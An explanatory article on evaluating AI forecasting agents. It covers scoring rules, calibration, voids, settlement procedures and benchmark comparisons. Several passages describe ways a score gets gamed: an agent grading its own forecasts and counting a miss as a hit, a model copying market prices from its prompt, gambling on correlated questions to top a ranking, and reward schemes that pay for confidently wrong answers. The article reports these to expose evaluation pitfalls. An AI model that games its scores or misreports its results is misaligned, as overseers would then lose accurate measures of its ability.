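WorldMonitor publishes AI forecasts about geopolitics and the economy. In July 2026 its founder presented a public scorecard in *We Grade Our Own Forecasts* (Habib, 2026). He described a ledger that held each claim, its probability and what would decide it, and promised "No retroactive editing". The post included Brier scores, a calibration table, results by subject, a comparison with betting markets and a count of voided forecasts. Habib pointed out the system's worst results and gave their publication as a reason to take the scorecard seriously.

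On 7 October 2026 the company added a warning to the post. An audit had found that some outcomes were entered in the ledger without anyone reading the data that decided them. The scorer had also counted some forecasts more than once and scored some at a later probability instead of the one first published. The company called the July figures unreliable and acknowledged that it had not always followed its stated method, so the figures are not evidence of how well the system forecasts.

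An outcome entered without reading the data is a guess, and it can make the score wrong. Double counting gives some forecasts too much weight and makes the record look longer than it is. Scoring a later probability instead of the first usually makes the forecaster look better, because more is known by then. If an agent says 40% in May and 95% on the day before a successful release, its squared error is 0.36 on the first forecast and 0.0025 on the second.

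Readers of the July post could not have detected any of these problems, because a correct formula produces a normal-looking table even from wrong entries. A fuller ledger would have made the problems visible. A field for the page that settled the outcome, and the value found there, would have been empty wherever nobody had read the data. Unique ID numbers would have shown the duplicates, and a timestamped first forecast would have shown the substitutions.

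The post had also suggested that other developers' agents could weight WorldMonitor's forecasts by their track record in each subject. The company now says not to do this while the audit continues. It did well to leave the original figures in place under the warning, so that anyone who relied on them can see what changed.

### Authors who grade themselves in public

Kurzweil's grades were hard to check because the reasons behind many of them were missing or disputed. Some authors now publish a reason with every verdict. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the coming year and grades the previous set. It keeps the original wording, gives a one-line justification for each grade and warns readers to be suspicious of partial grades. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses.

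| Predictions made in | Hits, partials, misses | Partials count as misses | Partials count half | Partials count as hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2024 | 31, 8, 20 | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| 2025 | 2, 5, 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years | 33, 13, 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The authors report the 48% and the 57%. The last column shows how much the results depend on the credit given to partials. The 2025 predictions are much worse than the earlier ones if a partial earns no credit, and slightly better if it earns full credit.

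A prediction was graded partial if it had the right direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company involved. If the condition was part of the prediction, a rule stated in advance would make this a miss, so 48% is the figure to compare with other yes-or-no records. Partial credit separates near misses from wild ones, but forecasting a quantity and scoring its distance from the outcome does this better, because the grader has no discretion about what counts as near.

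The authors apply deadlines strictly when grading their own predictions. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this a miss a year later and have not changed the grade, although chips were central to US export controls by 2022.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) assesses a detailed scenario of AI progress that the same group published in April 2025. Averaging over categories of prediction, the authors conclude that progress on the measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the pace they had described. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors prefer to average over categories because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power. This choice is hardly self-serving, since it makes the scenario look less accurate,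 but they made it after seeing the results.

One measure in the scenario was the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete 80% of the time. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory in the group's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph the group had published, which contained an error. The group reports both numbers, and 0.66 is the right one for judging the forecast as published.

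Their verdicts on the descriptive passages are looser. The scenario described coding agents taking instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. The authors found that this was not especially common but judged "the spirit of the prediction" correct, because people were using agents more autonomously. They had also predicted that chatbots would have no more outbursts as extreme as some in 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. Users only partly provoked xAI's chatbot Grok into calling itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, and the authors left open whether the incident counts.

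Because the reasoning is public, readers can find gaps in it, recalculate with other weights and see where a grader was lenient. For example, the scenario had put the leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, and the authors wrote that the real lead was more like 0 to 2 months. A commenter pointed out that they had not named the leader and asked how they could grade the prediction without doing so.

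Publishing reasons doesn't make the grader independent, though. The authors still choose which sentences count as predictions and where to look for evidence, and a reader who checks their reasons starts from those choices. An explanation written afterwards also can't replace a missing rule, because it only shows which reading the authors picked.

### Voids

Whoever settles a question must be able to void it, since otherwise undecidable questions get false answers, as they did with the Gemini agents. Metaculus calls a question ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. It scores neither kind. Bosse and colleagues put the share of questions Metaculus has historically voided at about 8%.

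Voiding also lets a forecaster discard failures. If the agent with 100 forecasts of 90% could void 10 of its 20 misses, its Brier score would improve from 0.170 to 0.099. A company can guard against this by publishing a second score that counts each voided forecast as whichever outcome gives the forecaster the worse score. This agent's second score would be 0.170, and the gap between the two would show how much its score depends on the voids.

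The reason given for each void also needs to be accurate. ForecastWatch used to label some excluded days as gaps in the observation data even though nobody had logged why they were missing. It now labels them "reason not recorded".

### A procedure for settling twice

For the supplier's database release, a company could combine these methods as follows.

1. The company gives each settler the question, the rule, the deadline and the deciding source. It withholds the probability and the forecaster's reasoning.
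2. Two settlers work separately. If code can read the answer, one of them is a program. If not, the company uses models from two different developers, or a model and a person.
3. Each settler answers "yes", "no", "void" or "too early", and saves a copy of the deciding passage or figure. A program rejects any verdict if the run record shows that the settler never opened the deciding source. A "no" also requires a check of the place where the event would have appeared, in this case the supplier's download page.
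4. If the settlers disagree, or either answers "void", a person who hasn't seen the probability decides and writes down the reason.
5. A person also rechecks a random sample of the verdicts on which the settlers agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.
6. For a week, anyone may dispute a verdict by citing the rule and the evidence. The forecasting agent may object too, but someone who took no part in the first verdict decides. As at Metaculus, complaints about unclear wording need stronger support if nobody raised them while the question was open.
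7. Corrections go into the record as new entries beside the old ones, and the company then recalculates every affected score.

The dispute period has to cover every question, because wording alone is a poor guide to which ones will be disputed. Wen and colleagues asked models to predict disputes from the rules of Polymarket questions, and the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

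This takes far less time than having people settle everything. Of the 1,499 questions, a person would have handled the 131 on which the Gemini agents disagreed and perhaps 100 more as a sample. At 13 minutes each, that is about 50 hours instead of 325. A company that wants to replace one of its settlers can first run the new one without giving it any authority. UMA did this with its AI settler, which posted its answers publicly while human proposers still submitted the ones that counted.

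## Calculating the score

Once every forecast has a recorded outcome, a short program can calculate the score. To see how the usual formulas work, suppose an agent forecasts whether each of ten suppliers will ship a release on time. It gives five of them an 80% chance, and three of those ship on time. It gives the other five a 20% chance, and one ships on time.

### Why the Brier score is proper

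If *p* is the stated probability and *y* is the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, the Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all forecasts. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 20% does the reverse. The outcome that the agent thought likelier came about seven times, and the other one three times:

(7 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.22

Some sources would give 0.44 for the same forecasts, because they add the squared error for "no" to the squared error for "yes". IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge*, a 2018 contest from a US intelligence research agency, used this doubled scale. Two published scores can be compared directly only if they use the same scale.

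Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a proper rule strictly proper if only the honest report earns the best expected score. The proof that the Brier score meets this standard is short. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* but states *p* expects to score

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

Both sides multiply out to *q* − 2*pq* + *p*². The forecaster can't change *q*(1 − *q*) by stating a different number, and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only if *p* equals *q*. Misstating a belief by 10 percentage points therefore adds 0.01 to the expected score, and misstating it by 30 points adds 0.09.

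Squaring the error is essential. Suppose a company averages the plain distance between *p* and *y* instead. The expected score is then

*q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*p*

For any *q* above 50%, the expected absolute error falls steadily as *p* rises, so the best report is always 100%. For any *q* below 50%, the best report is 0%. The agent's ten forecasts have an average absolute error of 0.38. If it had said 100% and 0% instead of 80% and 20%, it would have made the same three mistakes, but its average absolute error would have improved to 0.30. Its Brier score would have worsened from 0.22 to 0.30.

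Counting correct calls has a milder fault, which is that it ignores how confident each forecast was. The agent was on the right side of 50% in seven of ten forecasts, so it would score 70% whether it had said 51% and 49% or 100% and 0%. Under this rule, a forecaster can't raise its expected score by misreporting its probabilities, but it also loses nothing by doing so if each forecast stays on the same side of 50%.

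### What a confident error costs

The logarithmic score, the other common proper rule, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Many people reverse the sign so that lower is better, and call the result log loss. The agent's average log loss is 0.64, compared with 0.69 for always forecasting 50%.

The two rules differ most when a confident forecast fails.

| Forecast for an event that doesn't happen | Brier penalty | Log loss |
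|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% only slightly increases the penalty for a failure under the Brier score. The same change adds 2.3 to the penalty under the logarithmic score, as much as the entire penalty for a failed 90% forecast. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers training fast decision models, therefore recommends log loss where false confidence would be catastrophic.

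The Brier score and log loss can rank two forecasters differently. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives an example in which an event has a 10% chance of happening. One model assigns it 0% and another assigns it 25%. The first model has the better (lower) expected Brier score, 0.100 compared with 0.1125, but its expected log loss is infinite, while the second model's is about 0.40. If the event were the loss of a customer database, most companies would prefer the second model.

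With an infinite penalty, a single wrong forecast of 100% would outweigh any number of good ones, so programmers usually set a limit. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, restricted every forecast to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which capped the log loss at about 6.9. Under such a limit, a forecast of 99.9999% gets the same score as one of 99.9%, so the published rules should state the limit. Both scores are widely used. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one. The AI forecasting benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses Brier.

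Developers also use these rules as rewards when they train forecasting models. Turtel and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 settled news questions, once with each of five proper rules, and tested the results on 965 other questions. The Brier-trained model had a Brier score of 0.1648 and the log-trained model 0.1653, both much better than the untrained model's 0.1861. The model trained with a rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50% scored 0.1731. The main comparison used only one trained model per rule, so the tiny gap between Brier and log may be due to chance.

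The choice matters more if a model both answers a question and rates its own answer. Suppose its reward is 1 for a correct answer plus a proper score for its confidence, which it always reports honestly. With the negative Brier score, an answer with probability *p* of being right gets an average reward of *p*², so better answers always get more. With the logarithmic score, the average reward falls as *p* rises from 0 to about 27%, then rises, but stays below zero until *p* reaches about 65%. A model would therefore get a higher reward for an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, than for a best guess with a 50% chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) identifies this problem and shows that the Brier version avoids it.

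### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A score of 0.22 doesn't show what the agent did badly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts, using a formula that *Forecast verification*, a reference site by meteorologists, sets out. The first step is to group forecasts that state the same probability. The score is then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

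| Part | Meaning | Calculation for the ten forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Average squared gap between the stated probability and how often events in that group happened | ½(0.8 − 0.6)² + ½(0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.02 |
| Resolution | Average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency | ½(0.6 − 0.4)² + ½(0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | Overall frequency times its complement | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |

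Despite its name, reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is closely related to discrimination, and higher is better. The agent's calibration error comes from its five 80% forecasts, because only 60% of those events happened. If it had said 60% for those five, reliability would have been zero and its score would have been 0.20. The split is exact only if every forecast in a group has the same probability. Putting 78% and 83% forecasts in one group leaves a small remainder.

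Uncertainty is also the score of someone who gave every event its overall frequency, here 40%. This makes it a natural baseline for a skill score:

skill = 1 − (agent's score / baseline score) = 1 − 0.22 / 0.24 = 0.083

The agent's error was about 8% lower than the baseline's. This baseline is slightly too strong, because nobody could have known in advance that 40% of the suppliers would ship on time. Against a forecaster who always said 50%, the agent's skill would be 0.12.

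*Forecast verification* warns that the Brier skill score is unstable on small sets and isn't strictly proper. The second problem arises because the formula divides the forecaster's score by a baseline score that depends on the outcomes. Using the difference between the two scores avoids this, because the baseline then only adds a term that the forecaster can't affect. IARPA used a difference in its contest, subtracting the entrant's Brier score from that of a weighted crowd of human forecasters for each day a question was open.

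A raw Brier score needs a baseline because it depends heavily on the questions. Hoessly compares sets of events that each have an overall frequency of 50%. A forecaster who knows every true probability would score 0.25 if each event were a coin toss, about 0.17 if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and zero if every outcome were certain beforehand. Hoessly writes that a score of exactly zero should raise suspicion of a misspecified model or a numerical error, and advises against ranking models tested on different sets, even by a scaled score.

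### Calibration error and ranking

Expected calibration error is a popular alternative to Murphy's reliability. Code sorts the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width. In each bin it takes the absolute gap between the average forecast and the frequency of the event, and it then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in the bin. For the agent, the result is

½ × |0.6 − 0.8| + ½ × |0.2 − 0.2| = 0.10

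This is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems, because chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated forecaster an average of about 0.13 on these ten forecasts. Five events that are each 80% likely often won't happen exactly 80% of the time. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) analyses this bias for a squared version of the measure and shows that it becomes small only when there are many more forecasts than bins.

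The choice of bins also affects the error. Suppose two of the agent's 20% events had happened instead of one. With separate bins for 20% and 80%, the error would be 0.20. With one wide bin, the average forecast and the overall frequency would both be 50%, so the error would be zero. Averaging can also hide a single terrible forecast among many good ones, as *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out.

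A forecaster can exploit the bins as well. Someone whose honest and accurate beliefs were 80% for five events and 20% for five others could say 50% every time. All ten forecasts would land in one bin, where good and bad luck partly cancel. The calibration error would fall, on average, from 0.13 to below 0.10, but the forecasts would be useless. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) describes measures that remove this incentive. Code can compute one by adding up the differences between outcome and forecast within each bin, squaring each bin's total without dividing by the bin's size, and summing the squares. For honest and accurate forecasts, the expected result is the same however the forecasts are grouped into bins.

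AUROC measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting half. Four of the agent's events happened and six didn't, which makes 24 pairs. The agent ranked 12 pairs correctly, tied 10 and ranked 2 the wrong way round:

AUROC = (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the agent halved all its probabilities, its AUROC would stay at 0.71 because the order wouldn't change. Poorly calibrated forecasts with a high AUROC can still be useful, because a user can often correct the probabilities afterwards. It is harder for the user to add information that the forecasts lack.

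### One lenient verdict

Now suppose the agent decides for itself whether its forecasts came true. It gave one supplier an 80% chance of delivering on time, and that supplier shipped a test version on time and the finished product a week late. The agent counts this as a hit, and everything else stays the same.

| Measure | Correct verdicts | One miss counted as a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.16 |
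| Log loss | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Reliability | 0.02 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Skill | 0.083 | 0.36 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.10 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The agent now looks perfectly calibrated, and its skill score has more than quadrupled. Using more measures doesn't help, because they are all calculated from the same wrong verdict.

### The score a forecast implies

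If a forecaster believes the probability they state, *p* and *q* in the earlier equation are equal, and the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*). The agent's forecasts were all either 80% or 20%, both of which give an expected score of 0.16, but its actual average was 0.22.

A Metaculus employee writing as nikos (2023) explored this comparison in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*. An actual score well above the implied one suggests that the forecasts were too extreme or on the wrong side of 50%, while a score well below it suggests that they were too cautious. The formula also helps in judging a score on its own. In the essay, an oracle advertises a Brier score of 0.085. Even an ideal forecaster would need questions with true probabilities of around 91% or 9% to score that well, so the oracle has probably been answering easy questions.

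The statistician David Spiegelhalter devised a test of whether the gap between the actual and implied scores is larger than chance would explain. It divides the total gap by the gap's standard deviation:

Z = Σ(*y* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*) / √[Σ(1 − 2*p*)² *p*(1 − *p*)]

Each term in the numerator is one forecast's actual score minus its implied score. For the agent, these add up to 2.2 − 1.6 = 0.6. Each of the ten forecasts adds 0.36 × 0.16 = 0.0576 to the variance under the square root, for a total of 0.576, whose square root is about 0.76. Z is therefore 0.6 / 0.76, or about 0.8. A calibrated forecaster would get a Z above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time, so 0.8 is unremarkable.

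A direct count confirms this. If the agent's probabilities were right, each of the ten forecasts had a 20% chance of a surprise. There were three surprises, and a calibrated forecaster would have three or more about 32% of the time. So these ten forecasts can't establish whether the agent is overconfident. With the lenient verdict, the actual and implied scores are both 0.16, so Z is zero.

The test can detect severe overconfidence even in a small set of forecasts. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* applied it to forecasts of whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. On 18 economics studies, one forecasting method had a Brier score of 0.226 and a Z of 1.1, which is compatible with good calibration. On 21 social science studies, another method had a Brier score of 0.346 and a Z of 7.2, which indicates severe overconfidence.

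The exact size of such a large Z means little when there are few forecasts. If a forecaster says 99% ten times and two of the events fail to happen, the formula gives a Z of about 6, which would normally mean a chance of less than one in a hundred million. The true chance of two or more failures is about 0.4%, which is still strong evidence against the forecaster. A direct count or a simulation is a safer way to measure that chance.

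The test can miss poor forecasting. A forecast of 50% adds nothing to Z, because its Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens. As nikos notes, someone who always says 50% matches the implied score perfectly without knowing anything. Overconfidence on some questions can also cancel out excessive caution on others.

The sign of Z is also easy to misread. *Using Machine Learning to Evaluate the Value of Genetic Liabilities*, a study of high blood pressure, takes a positive value to mean that the predicted probabilities are too high. With the formula above, that is true only of forecasts over 50%. If events forecast at 20% happen 40% of the time, Z is positive because the forecasts are too low.

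### Checks that need no outcome

Some faults are visible on the day of the forecast. Suppose an agent gives a 40% chance that a supplier will ship by 30 June and, in a separate session, a 50% chance that the same supplier will ship by 31 May. If the supplier ships by 31 May, it has also shipped by 30 June, so the second probability shouldn't be higher than the first. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) uses the same pair of numbers in an election example and describes such contradictions as normal for language models, because each session runs without access to the others.

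A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. If it doesn't, someone who could bet at the stated odds would be certain to profit. In this case, the bettor buys a ticket for $0.40 that pays $1 if the supplier ships by the end of June, and sells a ticket for $0.50 that pays $1 if it ships by the end of May, which leaves the bettor $0.10 ahead. If the supplier ships by the end of May, the two payouts cancel. If it ships in June, the bettor collects another $1. If it ships later, neither ticket pays. Philosophers and economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

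Incoherence also worsens a forecaster's Brier score. For any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens. Here, replacing both numbers with 45% gives a better score. The table shows the sum of the two squared errors.

| When the supplier ships | Forecasts of 40% and 50% | Forecasts of 45% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| By 31 May | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| In June | 0.610 | 0.505 |
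| Later or never | 0.410 | 0.405 |

The guaranteed gain is small, and averaging the two numbers doesn't account for why they differ. One session may have found an announcement that the other missed. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* recommends going back to the evidence from both sessions and considering it all together.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten such rules. The simple ones include that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and that two wordings of the same question should get the same answer. Others involve conditional probabilities, such as the rule that the chance of both A and B happening should equal the chance of A times the chance of B given A. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, often broke even the simplest rule. On 58% of the pairs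 made from questions on forecasting sites, its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

More coherent models tend to be more accurate. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's stock returns, with every question in a separate session, and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against each model. It ranged from 0.2% of the amount staked for the most coherent model to 20% for the least. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but put the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found that the strength of the link depends on the check. On the forecasting-site questions, violations of the conditional rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score. On questions made from news articles, the correlation for an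 event and its opposite was −0.36, so models that broke that rule more tended to be slightly more accurate.

Part of the explanation is that better models do better on both tests. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to obey one or two of the rules, the forecasts became more coherent on those rules but not reliably more accurate. A company that rewarded its agent for coherence might therefore get one that passes coherence checks without forecasting more accurately.

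FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* extends the idea from logic to common sense. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade another European country besides Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts don't break any rule of probability, but they imply a seven-in-eight chance that Austria would be a target if such an invasion happened, which is implausible. FutureSearch, which builds forecasting agents, had a model look for contradictions like this and correct them. Agents that needed less correction were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85 across nine agents. The corrections improved all nine Brier scores, four of them by more than chance would explain. But recognising that Austria is an unlikely target takes knowledge of the world, so the measure partly reflects how far an agent disagrees with the reviewing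 model. Unlike the betting calculation, it is not a fixed rule.

Incoherence proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but coherent forecasts can also be completely wrong, and this can't be settled until the outcomes are known. Andrews and Sarkar's example is someone who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks, including the one for an event and its opposite. The agent with ten forecasts could also have passed that check by giving 20% to the opposite of every event it put at 80%, and vice versa, but its Brier score would still have been 0.22.

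### When the scoring code is wrong

Fixed code can also have bugs. IARPA's contest on HeroX had public and very precise rules. Entrants could update their forecasts every day. Each forecasting day ended at 14:00:59 US Eastern Time, and the last forecast before that moment counted for the next 24 hours. The scoring program was supposed to score every day that a question was open and average the results, but it left out the first day's forecast.

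For a question released on 1 January, the first forecast to count should have been the last one before the cut-off on 2 January. The program skipped it and began with the forecast for 3 January. This hardly mattered on a question open for months, but on one open for four days it removed a quarter of the record. It also removed the day when entrants usually knew least and a good forecast was most impressive.

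HeroX told entrants that the correction generally changed overall Brier scores by no more than 0.01. But the corrected scores showed that two more entrants, seb and Digital Delphi, should have been among the winners of the first milestone, which paid $750 to each of the top ten. Digital Delphi went on to win the contest. The winners of another prize, for forecasts made in spring, stayed the same, although their scores shifted slightly.

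The organisers could correct the error because they had kept the daily forecasts and the rules specified which ones should count. If the program had been the only description of the scoring, nobody could have shown that skipping the first day was a mistake. Correcting the code is different from changing the rules, which IARPA did later in the same contest. The main prizes required entrants to beat the human crowd on more than half the questions they attempted. In August, after examining the leaderboard, IARPA added smaller prizes with a threshold of one third and published the new terms.

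The contest's rules included worked examples of the cut-off. On the last day of a question closing at midnight on 31 December, a forecast at 14:00:58 would count and one at 14:01:01 would not. Before a contest begins, programmers can test the code on such examples and on a few forecasts scored by hand. Testing it on a question with a different forecast on each day would have revealed the missing first day.

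## Judging how much a score shows

A correct score measures how one forecaster did on one set of questions. A company that uses it to choose an agent assumes that the agent will do about as well on next year's questions. That assumption can be wrong if the set was too small, or if the agent copied someone else's forecasts or already had access to some of the answers.

### How many questions a comparison needs

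Suppose the company tests two agents on the same questions, and one has a Brier score 0.02 better than the other. To find out whether luck could explain the gap, the company subtracts one agent's squared error from the other's on each question. The average of these paired differences is the gap between the two scores. Their standard deviation measures how much the difference varies from question to question, and it determines how many questions the company needs:

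questions needed = (2.8 × standard deviation / true difference)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a winner between two equally good agents to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.15, detecting a difference of 0.02 takes (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 21² = 441 questions.

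| True difference in Brier score | Independent questions | Questions in groups of ten, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 | 198 |
| 0.02 | 441 | 1,235 |
| 0.01 | 1,764 | 4,939 |

With only 100 independent questions, the company would have about a 27% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02. An observed difference would have to reach 0.029 to be statistically significant, so any significant result favoring the better agent would overstate its lead.

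Comparing two agents takes fewer questions when they read the same news and give similar probabilities. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that FutureSearch's system beat the best single-model agent in its comparison by 0.010, with an interval of about ±0.003 over 1,810 questions. That interval implies that the per-question difference in score had a standard deviation of roughly 0.065. With that standard deviation, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 330 independent questions instead of 1,764. A company can estimate its own standard deviation from a small pilot before deciding how long to run a test.

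### Questions with a common cause

Ten suppliers may all buy chips from the same factory. If the factory closes, an agent that missed the news will be wrong ten times for one reason. The last column of the table allows for this by assuming, again for illustration, that questions come in groups of ten and that the paired differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The number of questions then grows by a factor of

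1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

which happens to equal the 2.8 in the earlier formula but has nothing to do with it. Since 441 × 2.8 is about 1,235, the company needs nearly three times as many questions. If it stops at 441, it has as much evidence as about 158 independent questions would give. With a correlation of 1, each group would count as a single question and the company would need 4,410.

Correlated questions also let a forecaster win a ranking by gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that has to forecast, as of September 2024, American politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. Suppose each party has a 50% chance of winning, and each of several hundred events has a 90% chance of happening under a Republican president and a 10% chance under a Democrat. An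 honest forecaster gives every event a 50% chance, while a gambler picks a party and forecasts as if it had already won.

| Forecaster | Expected Brier score if the Republican wins | If the Democrat wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Assumes a Republican win | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Assumes a Democratic win | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The honest forecaster has by far the best average score, but if all three enter the same contest, one of the gamblers will almost certainly come first. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said he had structured his answers to "maximize my probability of winning". Paleka and colleagues don't know whether language models do the same, and doubt that current models are consistent enough from one question to the next to do so. But gambling can be rewarded even if no model intends it. If a company tests fifty agents with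 different biases and keeps the top one, it may have picked the agent whose bias matched the election result.

The remedy is to test over several separate periods, each with its own starting date. Changing only the deadlines doesn't help, because a forecast made in September 2024 depends on the election, whether the question closes in March or October 2025.

### Baselines and copying

On many questions, an agent can get a good Brier score by copying the price on a prediction market, without doing any forecasting. People on these markets trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of $0.36 amounts to a forecast of 36%. A score of 0.08 may therefore show little forecasting skill, even though it is much better than the 0.25 someone would get by always saying 50%.

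This happened on ForecastBench, which asks 500 new questions every two weeks. Half concern data series such as inflation rates or counts of riots, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In the tournament version, each market question comes with its price from about ten days before forecasts are due. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was leading on market questions, ahead of several newer models. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and 26 of 122 matched them exactly.

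*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 423,396 settled forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions with the market's forecasts. Of the 527 entries with enough settled questions to test, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. After a correction for running 527 tests, none scored significantly better.

The correction matters because some forecasters with no advantage over the market will beat it by luck. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. If none of them had a real advantage, about two would still be expected to look significantly better, and two did. One was a system from the company Cassi AI, which beat the market's Brier score by 0.022. The other was the median forecast of a group of superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests), which beat it by 0.017.

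Dominus argues that the results for the superforecasters and Cassi's system should be read without the correction, because other people had singled both out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark had used as its human comparison since 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which had drawn attention by doing well on the same leaderboard.

The test also puts every entry at a slight disadvantage, because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt. On 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so an agent that copied the older price would look worse than the market. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than someone copying the older price would have.

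ForecastBench also runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price. It reports results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score) after an adjustment for question difficulty. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and always saying 50% gives about 50. The median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so on the whole the models made the forecast worse by departing from the price.

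An agent with web search can look up the market price and copy it even if the prompt leaves it out, and a model's training data may include older human forecasts. Paleka and colleagues mention a question on the site Manifold about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, which people had been betting on and posting their reasons about since May 2023. The researchers suggest giving every forecaster the market price and scoring only the improvement over it, which is also what matters to a company that can look up the price itself.

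### Models against superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, the highest-ranked AI entry, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if both sides were equally accurate, and none of these is low enough to rule out equal accuracy by the usual standards. Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. By 11 August, Dominus put the Brier Index scores at 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters.

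A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that the test had too few questions to detect a difference. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and by August 2026 only 57 of their market questions had settled. With the illustrative standard deviation of 0.15, 57 questions would give 80% power to detect only differences of about 0.056 or more. The gap between Cassi and the superforecasters on market questions is about 0.005. They also answered different questions, so comparing them requires an estimate of how hard each question was.

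Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their numbers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial reason to dispute the claim of parity. But the Forecasting Research Institute itself lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

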